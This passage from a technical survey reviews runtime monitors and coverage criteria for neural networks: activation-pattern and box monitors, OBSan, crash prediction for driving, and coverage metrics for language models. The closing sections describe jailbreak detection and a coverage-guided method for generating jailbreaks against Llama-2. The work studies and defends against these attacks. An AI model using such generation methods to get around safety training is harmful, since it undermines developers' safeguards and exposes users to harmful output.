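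Using fewer training traces reduces the number of comparisons, which faster code alone does not. Weiss and colleagues found that using a random third of the training data lowered DSA's AUROC on adversarial digits by less than 0.01. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023), Kim, Feldt and Yoo reported that scores based on 10% of the training data were still closely correlated with the full scores and took about a fifth of the time. They also found that the three versions of surprise largely agreed, which strengthens the case for the Mahalanobis version because it takes less computation. For testers who don't have the training data, Kim and Yoo's *DANDI* replaces it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images. They report that the resulting scores ranked test inputs as effectively as the usual ones.

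Surprise has done less well as a way to choose which images to label. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues found that the network's own output probabilities predicted misclassifications significantly better. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) compared all three versions of surprise with newer methods on 68 image classifiers that had received extra training for a new setting. Its own method, which uses how the extra training changed a classifier's behaviour, found more errors for the same number of labelled images. Both studies tested how well these methods find errors, but a strange run can still produce a correct output.

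### Storing the patterns seen in training

A surprise score does not by itself determine whether a car or medical device should rely on the network's current answer. One approach to making that decision is a *monitor*, which stores properties that held during training and raises an alarm when a new run breaks them. It is modelled on likely invariants and sanitisers in ordinary programs.

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the on/off patterns that the correctly classified images produce in the neurons of a late layer. When the network classifies a new image, a monitor checks whether the image's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class and raises an alarm if it isn't.

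Requiring an exact match is too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. In the earlier four-neuron layer, input A gives the pattern on, on, off, on. The activations (0, 0.1, 0, 0.3) give off, on, off, on, which differs from A's pattern in one neuron, so they raise an alarm only if the monitor requires an exact match. Input B has quite different activations from A but the same pattern, so it raises no alarm in either case.

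The number of acceptable patterns grows quickly. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 820 others that differ from it in one or two neurons. Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a *binary decision diagram*, a compact data structure in which looking up a pattern takes time proportional to the number of neurons. This becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers they monitor only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

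They tested the monitor on a digit classifier and, for stop signs only, on a classifier of German traffic signs. The last column below, calculated from the previous two, gives the share of all images that raised an alarm even though the network classified them correctly.

| Images | Differences allowed | Alarms | Alarms where the network was wrong | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 6.8% |
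| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 1.6% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 0.4% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 29.6% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | 12.1% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 4.2% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.1% |

Allowing more differences makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor then misses more errors. The digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of images. The strictest monitor caught about 69% of those errors, and the most tolerant caught about 16%. The team used the same validation images to choose the tolerance and report the results, so the alarms might be somewhat less reliable on new images.

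Cheng and colleagues point out that every pattern the monitor flags as new is in fact new. This may help with safety certification, but even the best setting in the table raised almost as many alarms on correct answers as on wrong ones.

### Boxes around normal activations

On/off patterns ignore the size of an activation. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead stores each neuron's lowest and highest activation. With two neurons these limits form a rectangle, and with more they form a higher-dimensional box. The monitor raises an alarm if the new trace lies outside the boxes for the predicted class.

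A single box per class can include a lot of empty space, which *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) identifies as a weakness of the method. If the training traces lie near (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box around them also contains (1, 1), although no training trace is near that point. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group each class's traces into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.

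To test this, they trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them images from all of the classes. The network could not classify images from the unseen classes correctly, so the monitor was supposed to reject its answers for them. The boxes detected many of these images, and checking several layers together detected more. Checking 10,000 digits took about 2 seconds with boxes and 17 seconds with Cheng and colleagues' patterns. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

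Henzinger and colleagues show false alarms in charts but do not give a figure for each dataset. On digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by about 9% removed the false alarms, but the monitor then missed some unknown digits. They also report that false alarms disappeared when they extended the boxes with test images of the known classes. This result was guaranteed, because they then ran the monitor on the same images and a box always contains the traces used to build it.

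A box can also serve as an inferred property of a layer, much like a likely invariant. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes how to combine such a property with a formal proof. An engineer first tries to prove that no activation vector inside the box leads to an unsafe output. The monitor then checks during use that the actual vector is inside the box. An alarm means only that the proof does not apply to that run, which may still be harmless. How often harmless runs raise alarms depends on how well the training data represent real use.

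### A sanitiser for compiled networks

Some devices run a network as a compiled program, without the software that researchers normally use to inspect it. *OBSAN* (Chen, Yuan and Wang, 2023) presents OBSan, a sanitiser for such programs. OBSan adds its checks during compilation and has two versions.

The first version stores the range of each neuron's activations during training. Even ordinary images can push a neuron outside its range, so the tool raises an alarm only when the number of such neurons exceeds a threshold. It bases the threshold on how many neurons leave their ranges during the last tenth of the training data.

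The second version of OBSan uses *gradients*, which measure how sensitive a result is to small changes in the network. Training calculates gradients from the correct answer, which is unknown during use, so OBSan calculates them from the difference between the network's output and a guess that gives every class equal probability. It stores the normal range of the gradients' overall size and raises an alarm when a run's value falls outside that range.

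Chen, Yuan and Wang tested both versions on three networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They ran each version on 10,000 ordinary images, 10,000 adversarial images and 10,000 images of a third kind.

| What OBSan checks | False alarms on ordinary images | Adversarial images missed | Other images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1.1–2.5% | 0–2.4% | 0.1–10.6% of photographs with patches of noise |
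| Gradients | 6.1–9.2% | 0–0.02% | 55.0–77.8% of chest X-rays |

The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate below 1.2%, but only one of these six results is that low. For gradients, the researchers set the limits so that 1.5% of a sample of training images fell outside, but the false-alarm rate on new images was four to six times that. This is probably because the network had already learned the training images, which made their gradients unusually regular. If so, testers should set alarm limits with data the network has not seen.

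Checking activations roughly doubled the running time. Several optimisations, including 8-bit integers, reduced the extra time to 48% on average, but the tool then missed 21% to 50% of the photographs with noise. With the same kind of optimisation, the gradient version's checks added 2% to 8% to the running time of unprotected networks that also used 8-bit integers. This version ran 34% faster than the original unprotected network because 8-bit integers speed up the whole network.

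The missed X-rays are the most striking failure because they look nothing like the training photographs. Chen, Yuan and Wang suggest that an unfamiliar image can still share simple features with the training images. For example, a picture of a fish may have the same yellowish colours and round shapes as a picture of a dog. The network may then process the unfamiliar image in much the same way as a familiar one.

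## Is an out-of-distribution input the same thing as an abnormal execution?

The X-rays that OBSan missed suggest that an out-of-distribution input is not the same thing as an abnormal execution, since these unfamiliar images still produced gradients in the normal range. A tester has to check separately whether the input is unusual, whether the internal trace is unusual, and whether the output is wrong. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, also lists the input, the internal representation and the output as separate things to monitor, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

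The distance between two inputs doesn't determine how much their execution traces differ. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 1 for both (3, 2) and (5000, 4999), even though these inputs are far apart. In a neuron that computes max(0, 100x − 100), moving x only from 1.00 to 1.03 raises the activation from 0 to 3.

### Cases where the answers differ

A classifier can give a wrong answer on an ordinary image. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows an unaltered photograph of a frog that a classifier labelled as a ship. The trace can also be ordinary when the answer is wrong. Even the strictest of Cheng and colleagues' monitors missed about 31% of a digit classifier's errors, because those runs produced familiar on/off patterns.

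Adversarial examples often look like ordinary images, because the pixel changes are small, but produce unusual traces. Distance-based surprise separated adversarial digits from real ones well, although likelihood-based surprise at one layer did worse than guessing against one attack. Researchers disagree on whether such images are out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues list them as one kind of OOD input, while Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, class them as in-distribution errors, although the two teams share members.

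A classifier can also label an out-of-distribution image correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in three steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but it still recognised the cat in one of the photographs at every step.

The X-rays are the opposite case, in which an unfamiliar object produces a familiar trace. A classifier has no way to refuse an image. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. If the car's trace also resembles a dog's, neither the output nor the trace will show that the input was out of distribution.

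Valentin and colleagues worry about an image that looks valid but whose trace lacks something important. They studied a network that locates the four corners of a runway for a landing aircraft and returns four positions even when there is no runway. They split its activations into 512 directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and trained a simple classifier to check whether the directions that normally accompany a runway were active. Using only 34 of them, the classifier distinguished images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96. However, the images without a runway were crops that left all four corners out of the frame, and the classifier had trained on examples of both groups. The study did not test the harder case, in which the runway is visible but the network fails to represent it.

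### What an alarm has to assume

An engineer who rejects unusual inputs to prevent errors assumes that the network is right on inputs that resemble its training data and wrong on the rest. An engineer who rejects unusual traces assumes instead that errors produce unusual activations in the layers that the monitor records, and that correct answers to new kinds of input do not.

Guérin and colleagues suggest judging monitors directly by the errors they catch. They define a network's *scope* as the set of inputs that it gets right:

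$$D_f=\{x:\ f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An input outside this set is *out of model scope*. Retraining the network changes its scope, whereas whether an input is out of distribution depends only on the data.

To test the first pair of assumptions, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three ordinary image datasets with nine kinds of OOD images, ran two networks on every combination, and used the known origin of each image to reject all the OOD ones. In most combinations with unfamiliar objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share on altered and adversarial images.

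The share of errors that a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network is 93.7% accurate on 10,000 ordinary images and then receives 10,000 images of objects it has no class for. It makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so the detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 unfamiliar images, it would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. If a system rarely receives unfamiliar inputs, a monitor could therefore detect all of them and still miss most of the system's errors.

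With brightened images, a detector can fail in the other way, by rejecting inputs the network gets right. At the middle brightness step, the network was right on 55.2% of the images, so a detector that rejected all of them would discard more right answers than wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that errors can be visible in the execution trace. Guérin and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations of a classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. The correctly classified images formed tight clusters, and the misclassified ones often lay outside them. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also built box monitors with and without the misclassified images. Leaving those images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, a small but statistically clear improvement, with about 68% of alarms correct either way.

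### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of evidence on a network that finds the runway in an image. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range engineers had specified for landing. Another checked four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, against those of the training images. The third drew boxes around the last-layer activations of correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images.

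The table gives shares of all images. The middle column, calculated from the other columns, shows what a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors caught by random rejection | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Internal activations | 4.0% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
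| All three | 9.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors catch about half of the errors, but they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch nearly as many errors. This is weak support for Dario and colleagues' emphasis on how the monitors complement one another. Only the internal monitor clearly beat chance on its own, catching about twice as many errors as expected by chance.

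The order reversed on images that the researchers had damaged with blur, fog or noise, where an unusual input was a much better guide to errors than an unusual recorded trace. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong 81.6% of the time. The image-property monitor rejected every image, but the internal monitor rejected only about 13%. The internal monitor may have rejected so few because it checks the activations behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to check when the network reports none.

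### Test inputs that no user would send

The same distinction matters before a system is deployed, because a coverage-guided generator can raise its score with meaningless images. In ordinary software, invalid inputs usually run separate code. For example, a square-root function checks for negative numbers and returns an error, so a negative input covers the check and the error message but not the main calculation. A neural network, however, runs valid and invalid inputs through the same neurons.

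Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often test generators produce out-of-distribution inputs. They tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. DLFuzz adds noise to an image and needs only one network, while DeepConcolic analyzes the network's calculations to reach uncovered neurons. To judge validity, they trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the same images as the network under test and rejected any image to which it gave a low probability. For handwritten digits, they chose the cut-off that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing.

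On average, the filter classed 42% of the generated tests as invalid, but it classed all of DeepConcolic's tests as invalid. For DeepXplore, the share depended on the type of alteration. It was more than 90% when the tool covered part of a digit with a patch and less than 1% when it added small black squares.

Coverage did not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones. On a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DLFuzz covered 24 neurons and 100 invalid ones covered 23. With DeepXplore, the valid tests covered 36, the invalid tests covered 35, and the two sets together covered 42. Dola and colleagues present the increase from 36 to 42 neurons (69.2% to 80.8%) as artificial. Some of it may come from doubling the number of tests, since another hundred valid images could also have covered new neurons.

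They also report that, across all networks, tools and four coverage criteria, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. But a third of all comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Without it, the share is a little under 60%, which still supports the main point that high coverage is weak evidence that a test is valid.

To fix this, Dola and colleagues built the filter into the search by adding the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured images that were both plausible and likely to make the networks disagree. From 200 starting images for each network, the change produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers, with neuron coverage at least as high. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check the results, so part of the improvement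 was to be expected.

### Does filtering find better errors?

Producing more plausible tests is only worthwhile if the errors they reveal are more useful. A network trained on cats can't be expected to recognise a fish, so an error on a fish may reflect missing training data rather than a defect in what the network learned. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied 42 networks with 1.2 million test inputs and found that accounting for the data distribution during testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than ignoring it.

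*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), a short follow-up, adds an OOD score to existing coverage-guided tools and treats a test as out of distribution if it scores higher than 99% of the ordinary data. On small colour photographs, runs guided by neuron coverage saved 24,646 error-causing tests without this filter and 10,983 with it, a fall of 55%. With k-multisection coverage, the fall was only 10%.

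Berend then retrained networks on 10,000 of the errors and tested them on 2,000 others. Choosing in-distribution errors gave accuracy 10.05% higher than choosing errors at random, while choosing only OOD errors reduced accuracy by 54.62% on average. Retraining on a generator's errors without filtering them can therefore lower accuracy substantially. The size of the benefit may depend on the 2,000 test errors, because a mostly in-distribution test set would favour a network retrained on in-distribution errors.

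However, the network correctly classified many of the tests that the filter treated as irrelevant. With neuron coverage, the filter reduced the number of correctly classified photographs by 62%, slightly more than it reduced errors. On digits, it reduced correct cases by 79% and errors by 13%.

### When the filter is wrong

All of this depends on the filter recognising valid images, and the filter is itself a neural network that can fail. Dola and colleagues repeated their check with a second type of generative model, PixelCNN++, which classed all of DLFuzz's digits as invalid. For one of the networks, the VAE had classed more than 99% of DLFuzz's digits as valid. Both filters had separated digits from clothing well, but judging a slightly altered digit is evidently much harder.

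Generative models can also assign a higher probability to a different dataset than to the one they were trained on. For example, a VAE trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles may rate images of house numbers as more likely. Dola and colleagues chose datasets on which this problem does not arise.

Riccio and Tonella compared automatic filters' judgements of whether images were valid with those of 220 people. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the network's labels, even if it looked unrealistic. Across five generators, the filters classed 84% of images as valid and agreed with the human judgements 78% of the time. The filters had particular trouble with complex photographs and with simple images that differed from the training set but remained clear to people. Losing the second group seriously weakens testing, because odd but meaningful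 images are among the most useful tests.

A valid image can also have the wrong label. Generators keep the original label on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the correct answer, but Riccio and Tonella found that it sometimes does. If an altered 4 now looks like a 9, the tool will record a mistake when the network correctly answers 9.

Invalid inputs are also useful for testing. Dola and colleagues suggest placing an OOD detector in front of the network, like the input check at the start of a square-root function. Valid images would test the network, and a broader range, including static and pictures of clothing, would test the detector. If the detector accepts an invalid image, such as an X-ray, it has a fault, whatever the network then does with the image. Images with deliberately altered pixels also matter for security, because an attacker may send images that no ordinary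 user would.

### Predicting crashes from the camera image

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether unusual inputs could give warning of a crash. Their tool, SelfOracle, ignores the steering network's activations and uses only the camera images:

1. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct images from normal driving.
2. Measure its reconstruction error on those images and fit a probability curve to the errors.
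3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold that only 5% of normal images should exceed.
4. While the car drives, average the error over several recent images and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

The experiments tested three steering networks on three simulated tracks, in normal conditions and with combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. The tool had to raise an alarm more than four seconds before the car hit something or left the road. The table gives results for the VAE-based version.

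| False-alarm rate chosen | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detailed results show that these figures come from different settings. Even at the 5% setting, SelfOracle did much better than a reimplementation of DeepRoad, an earlier input checker, which predicted 33% of the failures. But most of SelfOracle's alarms in altered conditions were false, as 405 preceded a failure and 1,027 did not.

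The paper also reports that predictions remained useful up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually. An alarm six seconds before a crash may have detected heavy rain rather than anything specific to the crash.

SelfOracle gives the same score to the same image whichever network is steering. This makes it easy to add to an existing car, but the score cannot reflect how well a particular network handles rain. In the altered conditions, two of the steering networks produced 196 and 209 failures that the tool had a chance to predict, and a more robust network produced 121. About a third of the alarms for the first two preceded a failure, compared with a fifth for the more robust one. An internal trace might help here, because it depends on both the network and the image.

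### Does looking inside improve the prediction?

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested that expectation on two driving systems. LaneSegNet uses camera images to map nearby lanes, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A LaneSegNet frame counted as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. A VAD frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than two metres from the path a human driver had taken.

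They first measured how novel the internal activations were, using a score much like likelihood-based surprise. Then they trained a *probe*, a small network that predicts failures from the activations, on examples of successes and failures. Finally, they trained similar monitors without access to the internals. The LaneSegNet monitors used only the mapped lanes and their confidence scores, and the VAD monitors used the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion.

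| Information used | LaneSegNet, AUROC | VAD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of internal activations (best version) | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| No internal access | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Internal activations added to the row above | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The first row bears most directly on abnormal executions. Unusual activations gave some warning of bad lane maps but were close to useless for VAD's planning failures (the VAD figure also counts predicted collisions as failures). The probe did far better, so the activations contained signs of failure that the novelty score missed. For VAD, however, the novelty score used the camera and overhead-view features, while the probe used a later planning layer, so some of the gap may come from the choice of layer.

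The last two rows show why a good probe is not enough to justify internal access. The planned path, the command and the car's motion together did better than the activation probe, which had an AUROC of 0.868, and adding the activations to those three signals gave no measurable improvement. VAD failed on 31.4% of frames under the broader definition that includes collisions. Discarding the riskiest fifth of frames reduced this to 20.0% using the probe, 17.1% using the three signals, and 17.6% using both.

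For the broader definition of failure, the probe scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path and command and 0.753 for the car's motion and command. Against either baseline alone, internal access would have appeared to help, but combining the planned path, motion and command raised the baseline score to 0.900.

The failure label in the VAD result depends on the planned path, which the monitor without internal access also receives, and this overlap could inflate its score. Advani and colleagues therefore tried labels that also required information about the surroundings. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, the probe scored 0.705 and the monitor without internal access 0.703. For plans that touched the edge of the road, the scores were 0.780 and 0.818, and combining both sources gave 0.802. The overlap explains some of the high scores, but the activations showed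 no advantage with the new labels either.

A monitor can also score highly by recognising difficult situations rather than individual mistakes. The driving command alone scored 0.795 at detecting plans that ended in the wrong direction, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

Internal traces may still contain useful information that the audit didn't detect. For LaneSegNet, adding them directly changed AUROC by −0.0135 (95% interval −0.0347 to 0.0080). Combining the scores another way raised AUROC by 0.0069 (95% interval −0.0021 to 0.0151), so a small benefit is still possible. The probes were also simple and used compressed summaries of the activations. A network computes its output from its internal states, so a complete record of those states should be at least as informative as the output, if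 a monitor can learn to read it.

Advani and colleagues tested only two systems. They scored VAD's plans against recorded drives, so a bad plan could not affect what happened next. LaneSegNet's failure measure left out lanes that the network missed entirely. Advani and colleagues call for tests under other distribution shifts, such as new cities or weather, where a network's output might become a less reliable sign of its own errors. The damaged runway images are a reason not to assume that internal activations would be more reliable there.

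## Do coverage criteria work on language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that take one image and return one answer. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so each neuron has a separate activation for every token. Its layers also contain *attention*, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens. Before measuring coverage, a tester has to choose which of the model's internal values to treat as neurons and how to combine each neuron's values across a text.

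### Which numbers to count

Ren and colleagues measure coverage over four vectors in each transformer layer. The first contains the outputs of attention's parallel parts, called heads, and the second is the combination of those outputs that attention passes on. The other two are the MLP block's activations just after its nonlinear function and the block's final output. Ren and colleagues leave out the intermediate vectors that determine how much one token draws on another.

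Of the four, only the activations after the nonlinear function have axes that the network fixes, so the earlier rotation argument applies to the other three.

How to combine a neuron's activations across tokens is another arbitrary choice. Suppose a neuron's activations on a four-token question are 0, 3, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.75, their maximum is 3, and the value at the last token is 0. At a threshold of 1, the neuron counts as covered only if we use the maximum. Ren and colleagues use the average, which gives a stable score for the whole text but can dilute a strong response to one word. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, use the last token of the query, because in the models they study only that token can draw on the entire query. They also measured coverage as the models generated their answers, and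 found that in the larger models the differences in coverage between kinds of query shrank as the answer went on.

Language models are too large for many of the older criteria. Boundary and k-multisection coverage need each neuron's range over the training data. Zhou and colleagues found that the hidden states (the vectors each layer produces) for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes, and they estimate that those queries amount to 0.0002% of the training data. A tester could save space by keeping only each neuron's minimum and maximum, but would still have to run the model on the whole training set. Criteria that count combinations or paths are already unwieldy in small networks and are infeasible here, since three layers of 10,000 neurons contain a trillion paths.

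Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only neuron coverage, the two top-k criteria, TensorFuzz's clusters and Neural Coverage (NLC). Ren and colleagues also kept the range-based criteria but measured the ranges on a limited sample.

### New text or new errors?

Ren and colleagues tested neuron coverage, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, causality-aware coverage, and NLC with and without its rule of skipping tests that would lower the score. The main results cover BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have 110 million to 7 billion parameters and are small by 2026 standards. Four tasks involved classifying text, for example by news topic or sentiment, and the other two were translation and summarisation.

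They first tested whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new text. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered versions. In one condition, the alterations were adversarial and changed the model's answer. In the other, similar changes to letters or words left the answer the same. Across 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type, their results show an average coverage increase of 4.6 points for the harmless changes and 4.8 points for those that caused errors. The paper gives the gap as 0.32% in its abstract and 0.28% in its detailed results. By any of these figures, nearly all of the increase came from adding text of any kind.

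A few gaps are larger than the average. In models that only generate text, such as Llama-2, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 1.9 points with noise and 4.1 points with errors, a statistically significant difference. So coverage contains some information about errors, but a higher score is weak evidence that the new inputs are failures.

Running more inputs can raise strong activation coverage even when the new inputs are ordinary. Suppose a tester measures each neuron's range on 5,000 texts, a sample size that Ren and colleagues mention, and then runs 5,000 new texts of the same kind. A neuron's highest value is equally likely to come from either batch, so about half of the neurons will exceed their recorded maximum by chance. With 10,000 new texts, about two-thirds will. On the classification tasks, the reported scores were 45–50% for the original inputs and 62–70% with adversarial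 inputs added. These scores match the chance figures only roughly, since altered copies are not independent samples, but the match suggests that many of the "strong" activations were ordinary values above limits that were too low.

### Diversity and guided generation

Ren and colleagues next asked whether coverage increases with the diversity of a test suite. They compared three suites: varied texts, an equal number of noisy copies of a small subset of those texts, and a larger set of such copies. They expected coverage to be highest for the varied texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. On classification tasks, 26 of 33 configurations followed this order, although the printed scores for one of the 26 narrowly miss it. On translation and summarisation, 18 of 22 configurations followed it.

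This is a better result than Yuan and colleagues found on images, where neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage both ranked noisy copies above varied photographs. The kind of noise may explain the difference. Pixel noise can disturb the whole image, while changing a word leaves most of a text intact, and averaging over tokens dilutes the effect further.

NLC ranked the varied texts first in all five cases, but it gave the full expected order in only one. In the other four, it scored the larger set of copies below the smaller one. This isn't obviously a mistake, because adding copies of the same texts doesn't necessarily make a set more diverse.

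The third question concerned the balance of categories. One suite had 2,500 texts from a single class, another had 5,000 from that class, and the third had 2,500 from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Coverage can therefore reveal a missing class, but these results don't show whether it can distinguish an even split from, say, a 70/30 split, which a tester would find harder to notice by other means.

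Finally, they used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words. It started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones. The table shows how many of the new texts changed a classifier's answer.

| Guidance | Answers changed, out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
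| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The three criteria together therefore added 4.56 percentage points, the figure in the abstract, while neuron coverage alone added 0.15. (The introduction's figure of 3.35% doesn't appear in the results.) In relative terms, the combined search found 29% more failures, which would be a useful improvement.

However, the guided fuzzer put altered texts back in its queue and altered them again, while the random search altered only the original texts. Repeated changes move a text further from the original, so they are more likely to change the answer, whether or not coverage was used to select the texts. Using all three criteria also keeps more altered texts in the queue. A fairer comparison would have put the same number of altered texts, chosen at random, back in the queue.

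### Ordinary queries and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues tested coverage on a different kind of failure, the *jailbreak*, which is a prompt built to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. They used four models, two of them without safety training, ranging from 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They began with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 of one other kind. The table shows the average increase in coverage of the attention layers. The middle column is calculated from the results for each model.

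| Criterion | Paraphrases of ordinary queries | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Top-k patterns again measure little beyond the number of inputs, since adding 500 queries to 1,500 increases that number by a third. NLC separates jailbreaks from paraphrases most sharply on average, but its increase for jailbreaks ranged from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage, which were more consistent across models.

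Adding queries also enlarges the suite, so replacing some of the ordinary queries gives a cleaner comparison. Replacing 500 of them with jailbreaks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 10.7%, while replacing them with plain harmful requests lowered it by 0.1%. The jailbreaks were made by rewriting the same kind of requests with attack templates, so the harmful subject matter doesn't explain the rise, which is probably due to the unusual form of the prompts.

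The results for models without safety training support the same interpretation. These models have no trained refusals to bypass, yet one of them, Pythia-12B, had the largest increase in neuron coverage (24%) when jailbreaks were added. Zhou and colleagues accept that unusual templates may explain the increase in these models. If so, a jailbreak that reads like an ordinary question might add very little coverage.

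Coverage of the MLP layers was much less informative, with neuron coverage rising by only 3.0% for jailbreaks. In Pythia, coverage had little room to rise because ordinary queries already covered 93% of the neurons in these layers. But in the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, it started at 52% and rose by just 1.5%, so saturation doesn't fully explain the small increases.

The team also used coverage to guide the generation of new jailbreaks for Llama-2. Another model rewrote five starting prompts over five rounds. In the guided version, the rewrite that raised coverage most became the next starting prompt, while in the other version the next starting prompt was picked at random. Successful jailbreaks reached 32 with guidance and 12 without it. But the counts were already 6 and 2 in the first round, before coverage had been used to pick any starting prompt, so chance may account for part of the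 final gap as well.

The most accurate application was a classifier that used the number of active neurons in each attention layer to label a query as ordinary or a jailbreak. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of both kinds and classifies one query at a time, so it no longer measures coverage. It made more mistakes on an unfamiliar set of ordinary questions, wrongly flagging 5% to 18% of them.

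### Coverage of harmful concepts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons have nothing to do with safety, so counting all of them adds noise. RACC, short for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, measures coverage along a few directions in a model's hidden states instead:

1. Choose a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories to be tested.
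2. Run the model on them and record its hidden states in four middle layers.
3. In each layer, subtract the mean and use *principal component analysis* to find 64 directions. The first is the direction in which the hidden states vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.
4. Run each test prompt and measure its position along every direction, which Wei and colleagues call its *concept activations*.
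5. Calculate six coverage scores from these numbers and average each score over the four layers.

For direction $v_j$, a prompt x with hidden state h(x), and the calibration mean $\mu_0$, the concept activation is

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

Suppose the mean is (2, 1) and the two directions are the axes. A prompt with hidden state (8, 4) then has concept activations of 6 and 3. The table shows how each of the six criteria uses such activations at its default settings.

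| Criterion | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | A direction whose activation exceeds 5 on some prompt |
| Top-k feature coverage | A direction that is among the two strongest on some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | One of ten intervals in a direction's range |
| Semantic cluster coverage | One of 32 clusters of calibration prompts, if it is the nearest cluster to some test prompt |
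| Pairwise concept coverage | A pair of directions that both exceed 2.5 on the same prompt |
| Cluster boundary coverage | A cluster whose centre is the nearest to some test prompt but more than 8 away from it |

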